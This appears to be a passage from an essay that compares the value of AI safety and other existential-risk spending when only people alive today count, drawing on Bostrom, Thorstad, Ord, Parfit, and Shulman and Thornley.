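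The benefits of AI are a much stronger reason against delaying it than against safety research. At the 2.5% yearly chance of dying in Bostrom's model, cutting AI risk by 0.01 percentage points would justify a delay of only about a day and a half. Research done alongside AI development does not require a delay. And if AI would give people longer and better lives, preventing it from killing them is worth more.

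### What is lost without lasting effects

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad grants that some work on existential risk may be so cost-effective that its benefits to people alive today justify it. He says his arguments do little to challenge such work, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

AI safety work may therefore still be worth funding if it protects only one century, but it would not outweigh everything else. Suppose $1 billion of it lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Counting only this century, that is worth 68 million healthy years, about seven times what the same money would achieve in public health. If the work turns out to be ten times less effective than expected, public health spending does more good. If survival would instead bring a million centuries like this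 one, the work could be more than six million times less effective than expected and still do more good than public health spending.

If only living people count, extinction also loses most of its special importance, because a war that kills everybody is about 1% worse than Parfit's war that kills 99%. Preventing nuclear war then matters more relative to AI safety work, since Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. A gradual loss of human control that killed nobody would count for much less than it does in the long-run case.

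Refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild civilisation would also be hard to justify, because they would save very few of the people now alive. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments pay for them according to how much citizens care about the distant future. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

They argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would otherwise reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave overwhelming weight to future generations. Both governments would adopt the cheapest and most effective measures, which would leave less risk for later measures to remove. In their example, engineered diseases carry a 1% existential risk, and safer laboratories or an early warning system would each halve it. The first measure adopted would remove half a percentage point of risk, and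 the second only a quarter.
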